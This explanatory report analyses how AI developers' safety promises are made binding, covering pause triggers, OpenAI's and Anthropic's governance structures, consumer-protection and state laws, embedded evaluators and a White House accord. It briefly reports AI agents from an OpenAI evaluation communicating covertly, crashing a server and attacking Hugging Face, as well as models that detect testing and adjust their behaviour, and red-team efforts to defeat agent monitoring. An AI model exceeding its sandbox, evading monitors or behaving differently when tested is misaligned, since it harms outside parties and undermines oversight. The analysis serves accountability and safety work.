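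One advantage of incident triggers, such as a rule that training must stop after a model escapes its test environment, is that the danger is no longer hypothetical. But they take effect only after something has gone wrong, and often only the developer knows that it has. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents a year and must pause for two weeks after each one they detect. If one detects nine and the other detects three, the first pauses for 18 weeks and the second for six, so the more careless company gets 12 more weeks of development.

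The attack on Hugging Face shows that a trigger's effect depends on what counts as an incident. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board as early as May 2026. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The attack began that weekend. OpenAI realized that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. A rule that required a pause after an attack on another company would not have been triggered until then. A rule that covered any unauthorized communication between agents might have stopped the tests in May, but it would also have stopped them for many harmless events.

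Combining triggers makes them harder to game. A law could impose a duty on a fixed date, or earlier if an independent tester found a certain capability or a serious incident occurred. To avoid the duty, a developer would have to mislead the tester, hide the incident and persuade the legislature to move the date. But each additional trigger also adds a risk of false alarms. If each of three triggers independently had a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 27 percent. Every false alarm would help those who wanted to repeal the law.

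## Ownership and board structures as commitments

The people who decide whether a commitment's trigger has been met often have a financial stake in the decision. A company can bind itself by giving such decisions to people who will not profit from breaking its commitments, much as a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does.

Suppose an early release would earn a company $10 billion but expose the public to expected harm of $15 billion. An executive who owns 1 percent of the company gains $100 million. A trustee who owns no shares gains nothing, so even mild concern for the public is enough to make her refuse. But she also gains nothing by refusing, and she has to oppose colleagues who have far more at stake and who probably supplied most of her information.

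AI developers have tried four legal arrangements of this kind:

- A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests.
- Under nonprofit control, a charity chooses the company's directors. The charity has no owners, and state officials can sue if its board neglects its purpose.
- Capped returns limit how much each investor can receive. Profit above the limit goes to someone else, usually a charity.
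- Special voting shares carry votes out of proportion to their claim on profits. Some carry no claim on profits at all.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed more money for computing than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

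Only a minority of the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could hold stakes in its subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI told investors it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

The cap on investors' returns could matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. Until then, an investor capped at 100 times their investment has the same incentives as one with no cap. The cap also proved easy to loosen. The Economist reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would raise a cap of 100 times to about 620 times after ten years. The nonprofit's board could have refused to give investors better terms, but OpenAI needed more capital and investors could take their money elsewhere.

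### The board removes its chief executive

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They clearly had the legal power to do this. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal in doubt. Late on 21 November the board agreed to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had changed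 sides and signed the letter.

The directors could legally have stood by their decision and lost most of the staff. But Microsoft already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology, so the staff might have continued the same work there, outside the nonprofit's control. Rogoff defended independent central banks on the grounds that overruling one takes time, but OpenAI's employees and investors got the board to reverse its decision in less than five days.

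The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman was an imperfect test of a safety commitment. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. The directors had given staff one vague sentence of explanation. Some employees might have reacted differently to evidence that a model had crossed a published danger threshold, although they would still have had shares to sell.

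### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Investors had pushed for a change. Those who had invested $6.6 billion that October could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank later reserved the right to cut a much larger investment if OpenAI did not finish by the end of 2025.

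The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could have rejected the change, but they had proposed it. Resistance came from former employees, outside critics and the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Attorneys general can go to court to protect a charity's assets. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

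OpenAI completed the restructuring that October. The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose it, on conditions that included the following:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- A safety and security committee of the foundation's board can require changes to a model or stop its release.
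- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must be people who don't sit on the company's board.

The rule about safety decisions is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, which lets directors trade safety against profit. But at the time of the restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only foundation director who was not also a director of the company. The others would have had to overrule decisions they had made or accepted as company directors. The conditions also did not prevent employees from leaving, and their threat to do so had defeated the board in 2023.

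The profit cap was removed, and the foundation instead received about 26 percent of the company's shares, with a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Suppose that investors' capped claims add up to $1 trillion and that they collect first. If the company eventually pays out $1 trillion, the foundation gets nothing under the cap but $260 billion from a 26 percent stake. If the company pays out $10 trillion, the foundation gets $9 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion from the stake, ignoring its right to extra shares. The new arrangement is therefore better for the foundation in most ordinary futures, and probably much worse in the extreme one that the cap was meant for.

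### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Its stated purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust owns Class T stock, which carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors.

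Anthropic's trust can now elect four of the company's seven directors, although one of the four seats needs an additional approval, as Zinner (2026) explains from the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and they choose new trustees by majority vote. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly and can act only through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out.

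Those directors have a larger financial stake in the company than the trustees do. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings holds stock units worth about $780,000 at the offer price of $83 a share, a trivial sum for a billionaire. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares, though any gain would stay in the fund.

The trust has not always had a working majority. According to the forum writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, one of the four board seats it fills was still empty in early October, after Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trust had chosen three of the remaining six directors and shareholders had chosen the other three. If the board had split along those lines, Amodei, as chief executive, could usually have broken the tie in his side's favor. The trust lacked a majority only because the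 trustees had not yet filled the empty seat.

#### Who can change the trust's powers

When Anthropic announced the trust, it disclosed that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the thresholds. The company's charter, as it stood before the listing, contained no such override; loops found that converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

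Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders are to get their own class of stock, Class E, which votes only on limited matters, presumably including this one. An escape clause makes some sense, because trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or corrupt, and nobody else could remove them. But in 2023 the chief executive and employees of OpenAI together defeated its board, and the override would let a similar coalition lawfully defeat the trustees. Requiring the agreement of someone outside the company as well would protect the trust better.

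#### Powers of review

The trust gained some influence over safety decisions in 2026, when Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with Risk Reports. The trust approves some of these reports and can request public or private reviews of them, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing outside reviewers. If a report covers a model that can automate AI research, the trust can also require a review by finding that the public version leaves out too much.

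These powers partly address the trustees' dependence on executives for information. They may be more useful than they look, because the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health and its newest member, Chris Stubbs, is an astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body. Outside reviewers could supply some of the missing AI safety expertise, but in most cases the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can go ahead whatever the reviewers conclude. To stop them, the trust would have to persuade or replace its directors.

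### What the stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Going public usually makes a company more answerable to shareholders, but Anthropic's founders took extra votes at the same time. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders had never held extra votes before, and that these were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

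A company owned by seven Anthropic co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of the seven can decide how to vote that share. Each founder also has about 1.6 percent of the total vote through ordinary shares, so if all seven agree, they control about 61 percent.

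Amazon and Google, the largest outside investors, own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of Anthropic's stock, in a class that can't vote on general matters. Their shares would generally gain votes if sold to an unrelated buyer, but the voting weight of the founders' share adjusts to stay at 50.1 percent (Libnanews, *Anthropic*).

Special votes for the founders remove one source of pressure to abandon a safety plan, because investors who dislike a delay can't vote out the people responsible. But they don't reduce the founders' own temptation to abandon the plan. At the offer price, each founder's remaining stake was worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, but that would still leave each of them about $4 billion. The trust is the part of the structure that could restrain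 them, and it keeps its right to elect four directors after the listing.

The trust's power also counts as control under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts Anthropic from the usual requirement to have an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the company used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee, which gives Amodei, one of the founders, a chance to object but not a veto.

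The listing also makes it easier to sue the directors under Delaware law, which seems to strengthen the commitment. Only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purposes. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2 percent of the shares, which for Anthropic would be $26 billion at the valuation of about $1.3 trillion reported by Scripps News. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Many more people can now sue if the board neglects safety, but they can also sue if it neglects profit, and courts give directors wide discretion in either case.

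The share sales also have opposing financial effects. Zinner reports that they raised about $117 billion after costs, against about $70.7 billion of contractual payments due in the twelve months from the end of September. That makes a delay easier to afford, but employees can now check the value of their shares every day. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and has since fallen by about a third. An employee deciding whether to support the trustees in a dispute would know roughly how much money she might lose.

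The founders and the trust share control for now, but the founders' control could eventually lapse. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment. The board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. The trust would keep its right to elect a majority of directors, and no other shareholder would have a comparable block of votes.

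### The Windfall Clause

OpenAI's cap limited what investors could earn. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed a related promise. A developer would agree years in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity, though most companies would never earn enough to owe anything.

The clause works like income tax brackets, with each bracket defined as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The table applies the paper's illustrative rates to an annual profit of $3 trillion, assuming a gross world product of $120 trillion.

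| Part of the annual profit | Share of world product | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion | Up to 0.1 percent | 0 percent | $0 |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent | $10.8 billion |
| $1.2 trillion to $3 trillion | 1 to 2.5 percent | 20 percent | $360 billion |

The company would owe $370.8 billion, or about 12 percent of its profit. A rate of 50 percent would apply to any profit above 10 percent of world product. A company with a profit of $200 billion would owe only $0.8 billion.

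Signing early is cheap because a windfall looks unlikely and distant. Suppose a developer sees a 1 percent chance of a single $3 trillion year, twenty years from now, and uses a discount rate of 10 percent a year. The promise costs it about $550 million in today's money, and goodwill from governments, employees and the public might be worth that much. If it waits until the windfall is two years away and has a 50 percent chance, the same promise costs about $153 billion. Early on, developers also don't know which of them will win, so each may value the others' promises.

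The clause handicaps a developer less than a pause does, because the developer pays only after it has succeeded. For the same reason, the clause does little for safety. A high enough rate would make winning a race less valuable, but 1 percent would not.

#### Whether a court would enforce it

O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that directors of a Delaware company could probably make such a promise lawfully, though a shareholder might object that they have no right to give away so much. American courts have long allowed corporate gifts, including a New Jersey manufacturer's $1,500 donation to Princeton University in a well-known 1953 case. Delaware courts ask whether a gift is reasonable, and in one influential decision the court used the limits on tax deductions for charity as a guide. The federal limit for companies is now 10 percent of taxable income, so a payment of 12 percent might look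 excessive, but the directors could answer that the promise was inexpensive when they made it. A public benefit corporation would have an easier case, because its directors are supposed to consider more than profit.

Someone also has to be able to sue the company if it breaks its promise. Courts generally don't enforce a mere announcement of future donations. A signed contract with a named charity would be stronger, especially if the charity gave something in return. Several developers could also exchange promises, but they might agree to release one another just before the first payment.

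Even with a good contract, the company could move the profitable business into a new subsidiary, or spend the money on salaries and computing so that no profit remained. With hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, it would have a strong incentive to try. A lawyer could draft against the obvious tricks, but not against every trick the company might invent over twenty years. It would be hard to find a court with experience of a claim this size, and a government might prefer to tax a company that earned 2.5 percent of world product.

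### Whether such structures give way

Both OpenAI episodes support the claim that these structures yield to employees and investors. The nonprofit had formal power each time, but it needed staff in 2023 and capital in 2025, and it controlled neither. Anthropic similarly depends on outsiders. Its suppliers have few votes, but Zinner notes that their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. There is no evidence that suppliers have used these contracts to influence Anthropic's decisions.

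The restructuring is also the best evidence that structures matter. Because a charity controlled OpenAI, two attorneys general had the standing to bargain over its future. An ordinary company could have made the change without asking them. In the resulting compromise, the nonprofit kept the control that OpenAI had planned to remove, but OpenAI dropped its profit cap.

A controlling foundation can also win a dispute when employees don't revolt. In October 2025 the chair and six other directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drugmaker, agreed to step down after a disagreement with the foundation that holds most of its votes. Employees didn't leave en masse, perhaps because they couldn't take the company's factories and patents with them. But the foundation wanted faster commercial change, so the case provides little evidence about whether a foundation could impose a costly safety measure.

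Anthropic's delay in November partly fits the more favorable view. Less than two weeks after the listing, its founders could put off training without fear that shareholders would remove them. But Amodei announced the delay himself, so it doesn't show that the trust could have imposed one on him. A launch that the founders wanted and the trustees opposed would test that.

If a board tried to dismiss a popular chief executive, employees would probably decide the outcome. Their bargaining power may shrink if AI systems take over more of the research. That would make the dismissal easier, but it would also leave fewer people who could refuse to carry out an unsafe order.

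Anthropic's trustees would have a better chance of delaying a launch if they had used their smaller powers first. OpenAI's directors began with their largest power, firing the CEO, and explained themselves badly afterwards. Anthropic's trustees can keep their seats on the board filled and ask for public reviews of Risk Reports when no launch is in dispute. If they later wanted a delay, they could show employees a record of criticism from people with no stake in the dispute.

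## Who can enforce a developer's promises

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's foundation have to restrain their companies from within, and they depend on company staff for information. A regulator or a court would be harder for a company to pressure. But outsiders can enforce a promise only if it is clear what would count as breaking it and they can find out whether the company has done so.

### Promises that nobody enforced

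In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Nine more companies joined over the next year. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models by attacking them (red-teaming), protect unreleased model weights and publicly report their models' limitations.

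*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on how well they had kept the eight commitments. It divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. A company got one point for an indicator if documents it had published about itself by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

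The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The worst results were on protecting model weights, where the average across three indicators was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues found that, 17 months after the first companies signed, outsiders could not confirm about half of what the companies had promised. A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because companies have good reasons not to reveal their defenses to thieves, and some signatories largely don't develop models. High scores are also hard to interpret, because the researchers could not tell whether companies had done anything they would not have done anyway.

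The original text of the commitments also covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leader could argue that they did not apply to its models.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A list that METR published that month includes policies from eight of the signatories, several of which had appeared only days before the summit. The public deadline seems to have had some effect, even though there was no penalty for missing it. But xAI published only a draft, promised a final version within three months and took about six.

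In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and no one was responsible for settling the dispute.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that it had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent.

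Even this promise is hard to enforce. OpenAI could say that it had until July 2027, or that the work of other teams counted. The promise also shrank as a share of OpenAI's computing power because it covered only what the company had secured by 2023. If a company's supply doubles every year, a fifth of its original supply is only 2.5 percent of its supply three years later. A promise of a set number of chip-hours per quarter, confirmed by an outside accountant, would have been much easier to check.

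### When a broken promise is deception

American consumer-protection law can turn a public promise into a legal duty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC's case against Facebook shows how slowly a regulator can enforce a company's promises. In 2011 the agency accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly making it public. Facebook paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it accepted a 20-year order that required it to protect users' privacy and hire outside auditors. After the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million users, the FTC accused Facebook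 of violating the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. This was about 9 percent of its revenue in the previous year, but it came eight years after the original complaint, and an AI model can become obsolete in less than a year.

Promises about AI safety are also harder to enforce under the law than promises about privacy. A customer who pays for a chatbot may care what happens to her data, but the FTC would have to show that she cares whether the developer delayed an internal training run. Vague promises carry less legal risk for companies, because it is hard to prove that a control was not "robust".

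A company that changes a promise may still be held to the original. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading program. The company had promised not to rent out customers' personal information, then rented it out and rewrote its privacy policy. The FTC objected to applying the new policy to information that customers had provided under the old one, and Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. By analogy, a developer might have to keep a promise that customers had already relied on, but it could probably announce weaker safeguards for its next model.

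On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An investigation lets the FTC demand internal documents that outsiders could not otherwise obtain, but it does not mean the agency has accused anyone of deception.

### Laws that attach duties to safety frameworks

State legislatures have begun to require companies to adopt safety frameworks and follow them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report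 certain dangers and prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, but it requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, and its maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 also imposes duties tied to the frameworks that developers publish.

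A company can still weaken its framework. California requires it to publish any material change within 30 days and explain the reason, but not to show that the new version is as safe as the old one. This requirement resembles an escape clause whose only penalty is public embarrassment. The law does prohibit a company from secretly ignoring its framework, because the company must follow the published version until it changes that version.

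Companies also choose the wording of their promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company treated as high-risk for cyberattacks. The group said OpenAI's framework required additional safeguards for models at that level. According to *Fortune*, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. A court could decide which reading is better, but OpenAI can remove the ambiguity for future models by rewording the requirement.

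The fines are too small to deter much by themselves. If releasing a model early earns a company $200 million and the state has a 50 percent chance of proving one violation, the expected fine is $500,000. The law probably has more effect through the evidence it produces, since prosecutors, shareholders and journalists can point to a specific false report or missed deadline.

### Contracts, deposits and liability

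A developer could voluntarily put more money at stake, for example by promising its business customers a refund if it releases a model before finishing certain tests. Customers would have a reason to check whether the tests were finished, but many also want new models early and might agree to waive the refund.

A forfeitable deposit does not depend on customers. In the example above, the deposit would have to exceed $400 million to deter a company with a 50 percent chance of being caught. The cost could be much lower for a company that keeps its word. If the deposit earns 4 percent a year and the company could have earned 10 percent by investing the money itself, the deposit costs it $24 million a year.

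The difficult part is deciding who would receive the money. A rival or campaign group that stood to gain $400 million would falsely accuse the developer of breaches. A charity with no role in judging the breach would be safer, but American courts usually refuse to enforce a contractual payment that is far larger than the recipient's likely loss. The developer would do better to hand the money to an independent trustee in advance, with instructions about when to return it.

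Similarly, federal law has required American coal companies since 1977 to guarantee the cost of restoring land before they mine it. Some states let large companies back this guarantee with only their own finances, on the theory that they would always be able to pay. In 2015 and 2016 three of the largest, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, went bankrupt with more than $2 billion of these guarantees outstanding. Wyoming settled for a $61 million priority claim to back Alpha's $411 million in obligations. An AI developer's deposit should therefore be cash or a third party's guarantee, not the developer's own shares, which might lose their value after a serious accident.

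Liability for harm puts money at stake even if the developer promised nothing. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI violated a California computer-crime law and that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. California also sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

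In a negligence lawsuit, a court might treat a company's failure to follow its own published framework as evidence of carelessness. Liability works less well against the largest risks, because a company can't fully pay for damage that exceeds its worth, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe can't compensate the people who died.

### Outsiders inside the company

Most of these ways to enforce a promise depend on someone discovering that the developer has broken it. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have started admitting embedded evaluators, people from other organizations who examine models and safety practices from inside the company.

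Anthropic gave six METR employees employee-level access on 15 October. They have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Not seeing the architecture is a limitation, though METR can say publicly if it prevents them from reaching a conclusion.

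Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Organizations at the middle level will be able to publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, is at the lowest level and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its own pilot program in November, with four organizations:

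- Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire is analyzing models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings.
- METR is examining alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, in a six-week project described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

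Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since employees don't need permission to ask each other what went wrong.

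#### What evaluators may publish

An evaluator who can't disclose a serious problem can do little to enforce a developer's promises. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and its talks had changed by 8 October.

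Under the terms Anthropic announced a week later, it can't veto METR's findings but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This is a sensible compromise, because readers who learn that METR objects to a removal know to be suspicious. OpenAI also removes confidential information and says evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

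#### Who chooses and pays them

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR, at least, does not need their money. It says it relies mainly on donations and accepts none from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments. But it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies and depends on them for access, so it still has something to lose by annoying them. Faculty is a commercial firm with other business to win, and is part of the consultancy Accenture, which works with Anthropic.

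The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), which studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent checks found that 59 percent did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

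The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. But a common fund and random assignment would be easy to copy, and evaluators might criticize a developer more freely if it could not replace them.

#### Whether evaluators can stop anything

Embedded evaluators can publish criticism but cannot stop a model's release. Infobae reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Those examiners have more power than METR because their agencies can order a bank to change its behavior.

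Bank supervisors have missed some large problems and been slow to act on others. In 2012, more than 100 examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, but none worked in the office whose trades lost over $6 billion. Supervisors found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed in 2023, but they were slow to force the bank to fix them, and it had 31 unresolved findings. An evaluator with a narrow assignment at OpenAI could likewise miss a serious problem outside that assignment. METR could find problems at Anthropic but have even less authority than the bank supervisors had to get them fixed.

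Outside evaluators with access to a developer's systems can find weaknesses in them. METR lists two projects in which its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat a company's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. One was at Anthropic in March, and the other, with a Redwood Research employee, was at OpenAI in October. Both found new vulnerabilities. Such findings help a developer that wants to fix its weaknesses, but a developer that wants to hurry could still release the model after reading the report.

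Evaluation also has a technical limit, because recent models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Even an evaluator with full access to a model could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about it, which is one reason Anthropic says evaluators must be able to recognize a failed test.

### The White House accord

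On 29 September 2026 President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four measures at length. Each company is to:

1. monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack other systems;
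2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and fixing any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the same thing;
4. name an independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

These duties apply throughout training and deployment, and a company has to do more only if it finds a problem. The accord contains no thresholds, so no model, however dangerous, would trigger a pause under it.

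The company, its auditor and its board committee judge whether the controls are working. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The standard is also weak, because the outside auditor has to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could truthfully approve a system that blocks half of all dangerous requests if the company had designed it to block half.

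Facebook's privacy audits had a similar flaw. Facebook hired PricewaterhouseCoopers to meet the FTC's order, and the firm found its privacy controls effective in a period when Facebook already knew about Cambridge Analytica. The FTC's 2019 settlement then required an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board. This committee was much like the safety committees in the accord, except that Facebook was legally obliged to have it.

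The agreement sets no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding", and a company that broke it would face consequences only from bad publicity or from an agency that decided to treat the breach as deception. The agreement also does not make it difficult to leave. The companies will write the standards that restrain them, since they agreed to meet regularly to update them.

The accord places no duties on rivals that did not sign it. This matters less than it would for a promise to pause. Signatories can easily keep the accord while competing, mainly because monitoring and audits cost a large company little and don't require it to wait.

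On 3 December the White House announced deadlines, which CNA (2026) lists as follows:

| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

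The deadlines are an improvement, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. The words "aim to" weaken the last deadline, since a company that tries to arrange a meeting and fails has arguably kept its promise. Anthropic and OpenAI may also be able to meet the auditor deadline with evaluators they already have. OpenAI has said its November program supports its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz worries that the company is using this weaker promise to replace Altman's pledge.

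### Whether public promises and existing agencies are enough

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a good case for the accord. The companies have described their duties in public, so the FTC may be able to act if they don't fulfill them. Specialist auditors can find flaws before anyone is hurt, and companies can choose auditors without waiting for the government to license them. If an accident happens, the audit record will help courts distinguish recklessness from bad luck. These arrangements can change as the technology does, whereas a detailed law might be out of date within a year.

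Cato also admits that the accord does not specify what counts as a robust control or whether a company that passes an audit is safe from prosecution. A new developer that never signed would break no promise by ignoring the accord, although courts might eventually treat it as the industry's standard of care. Cato worries most that the government could use the unclear rules to punish a company it dislikes, which is a reasonable fear after the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

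The opposite danger is that the government does nothing. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, and Duball notes that he left out the FTC. Trump had removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025, so its willingness to challenge the companies may depend on whether he wants it to. He also opposes federal legislation, and the accord was partly a substitute for it.

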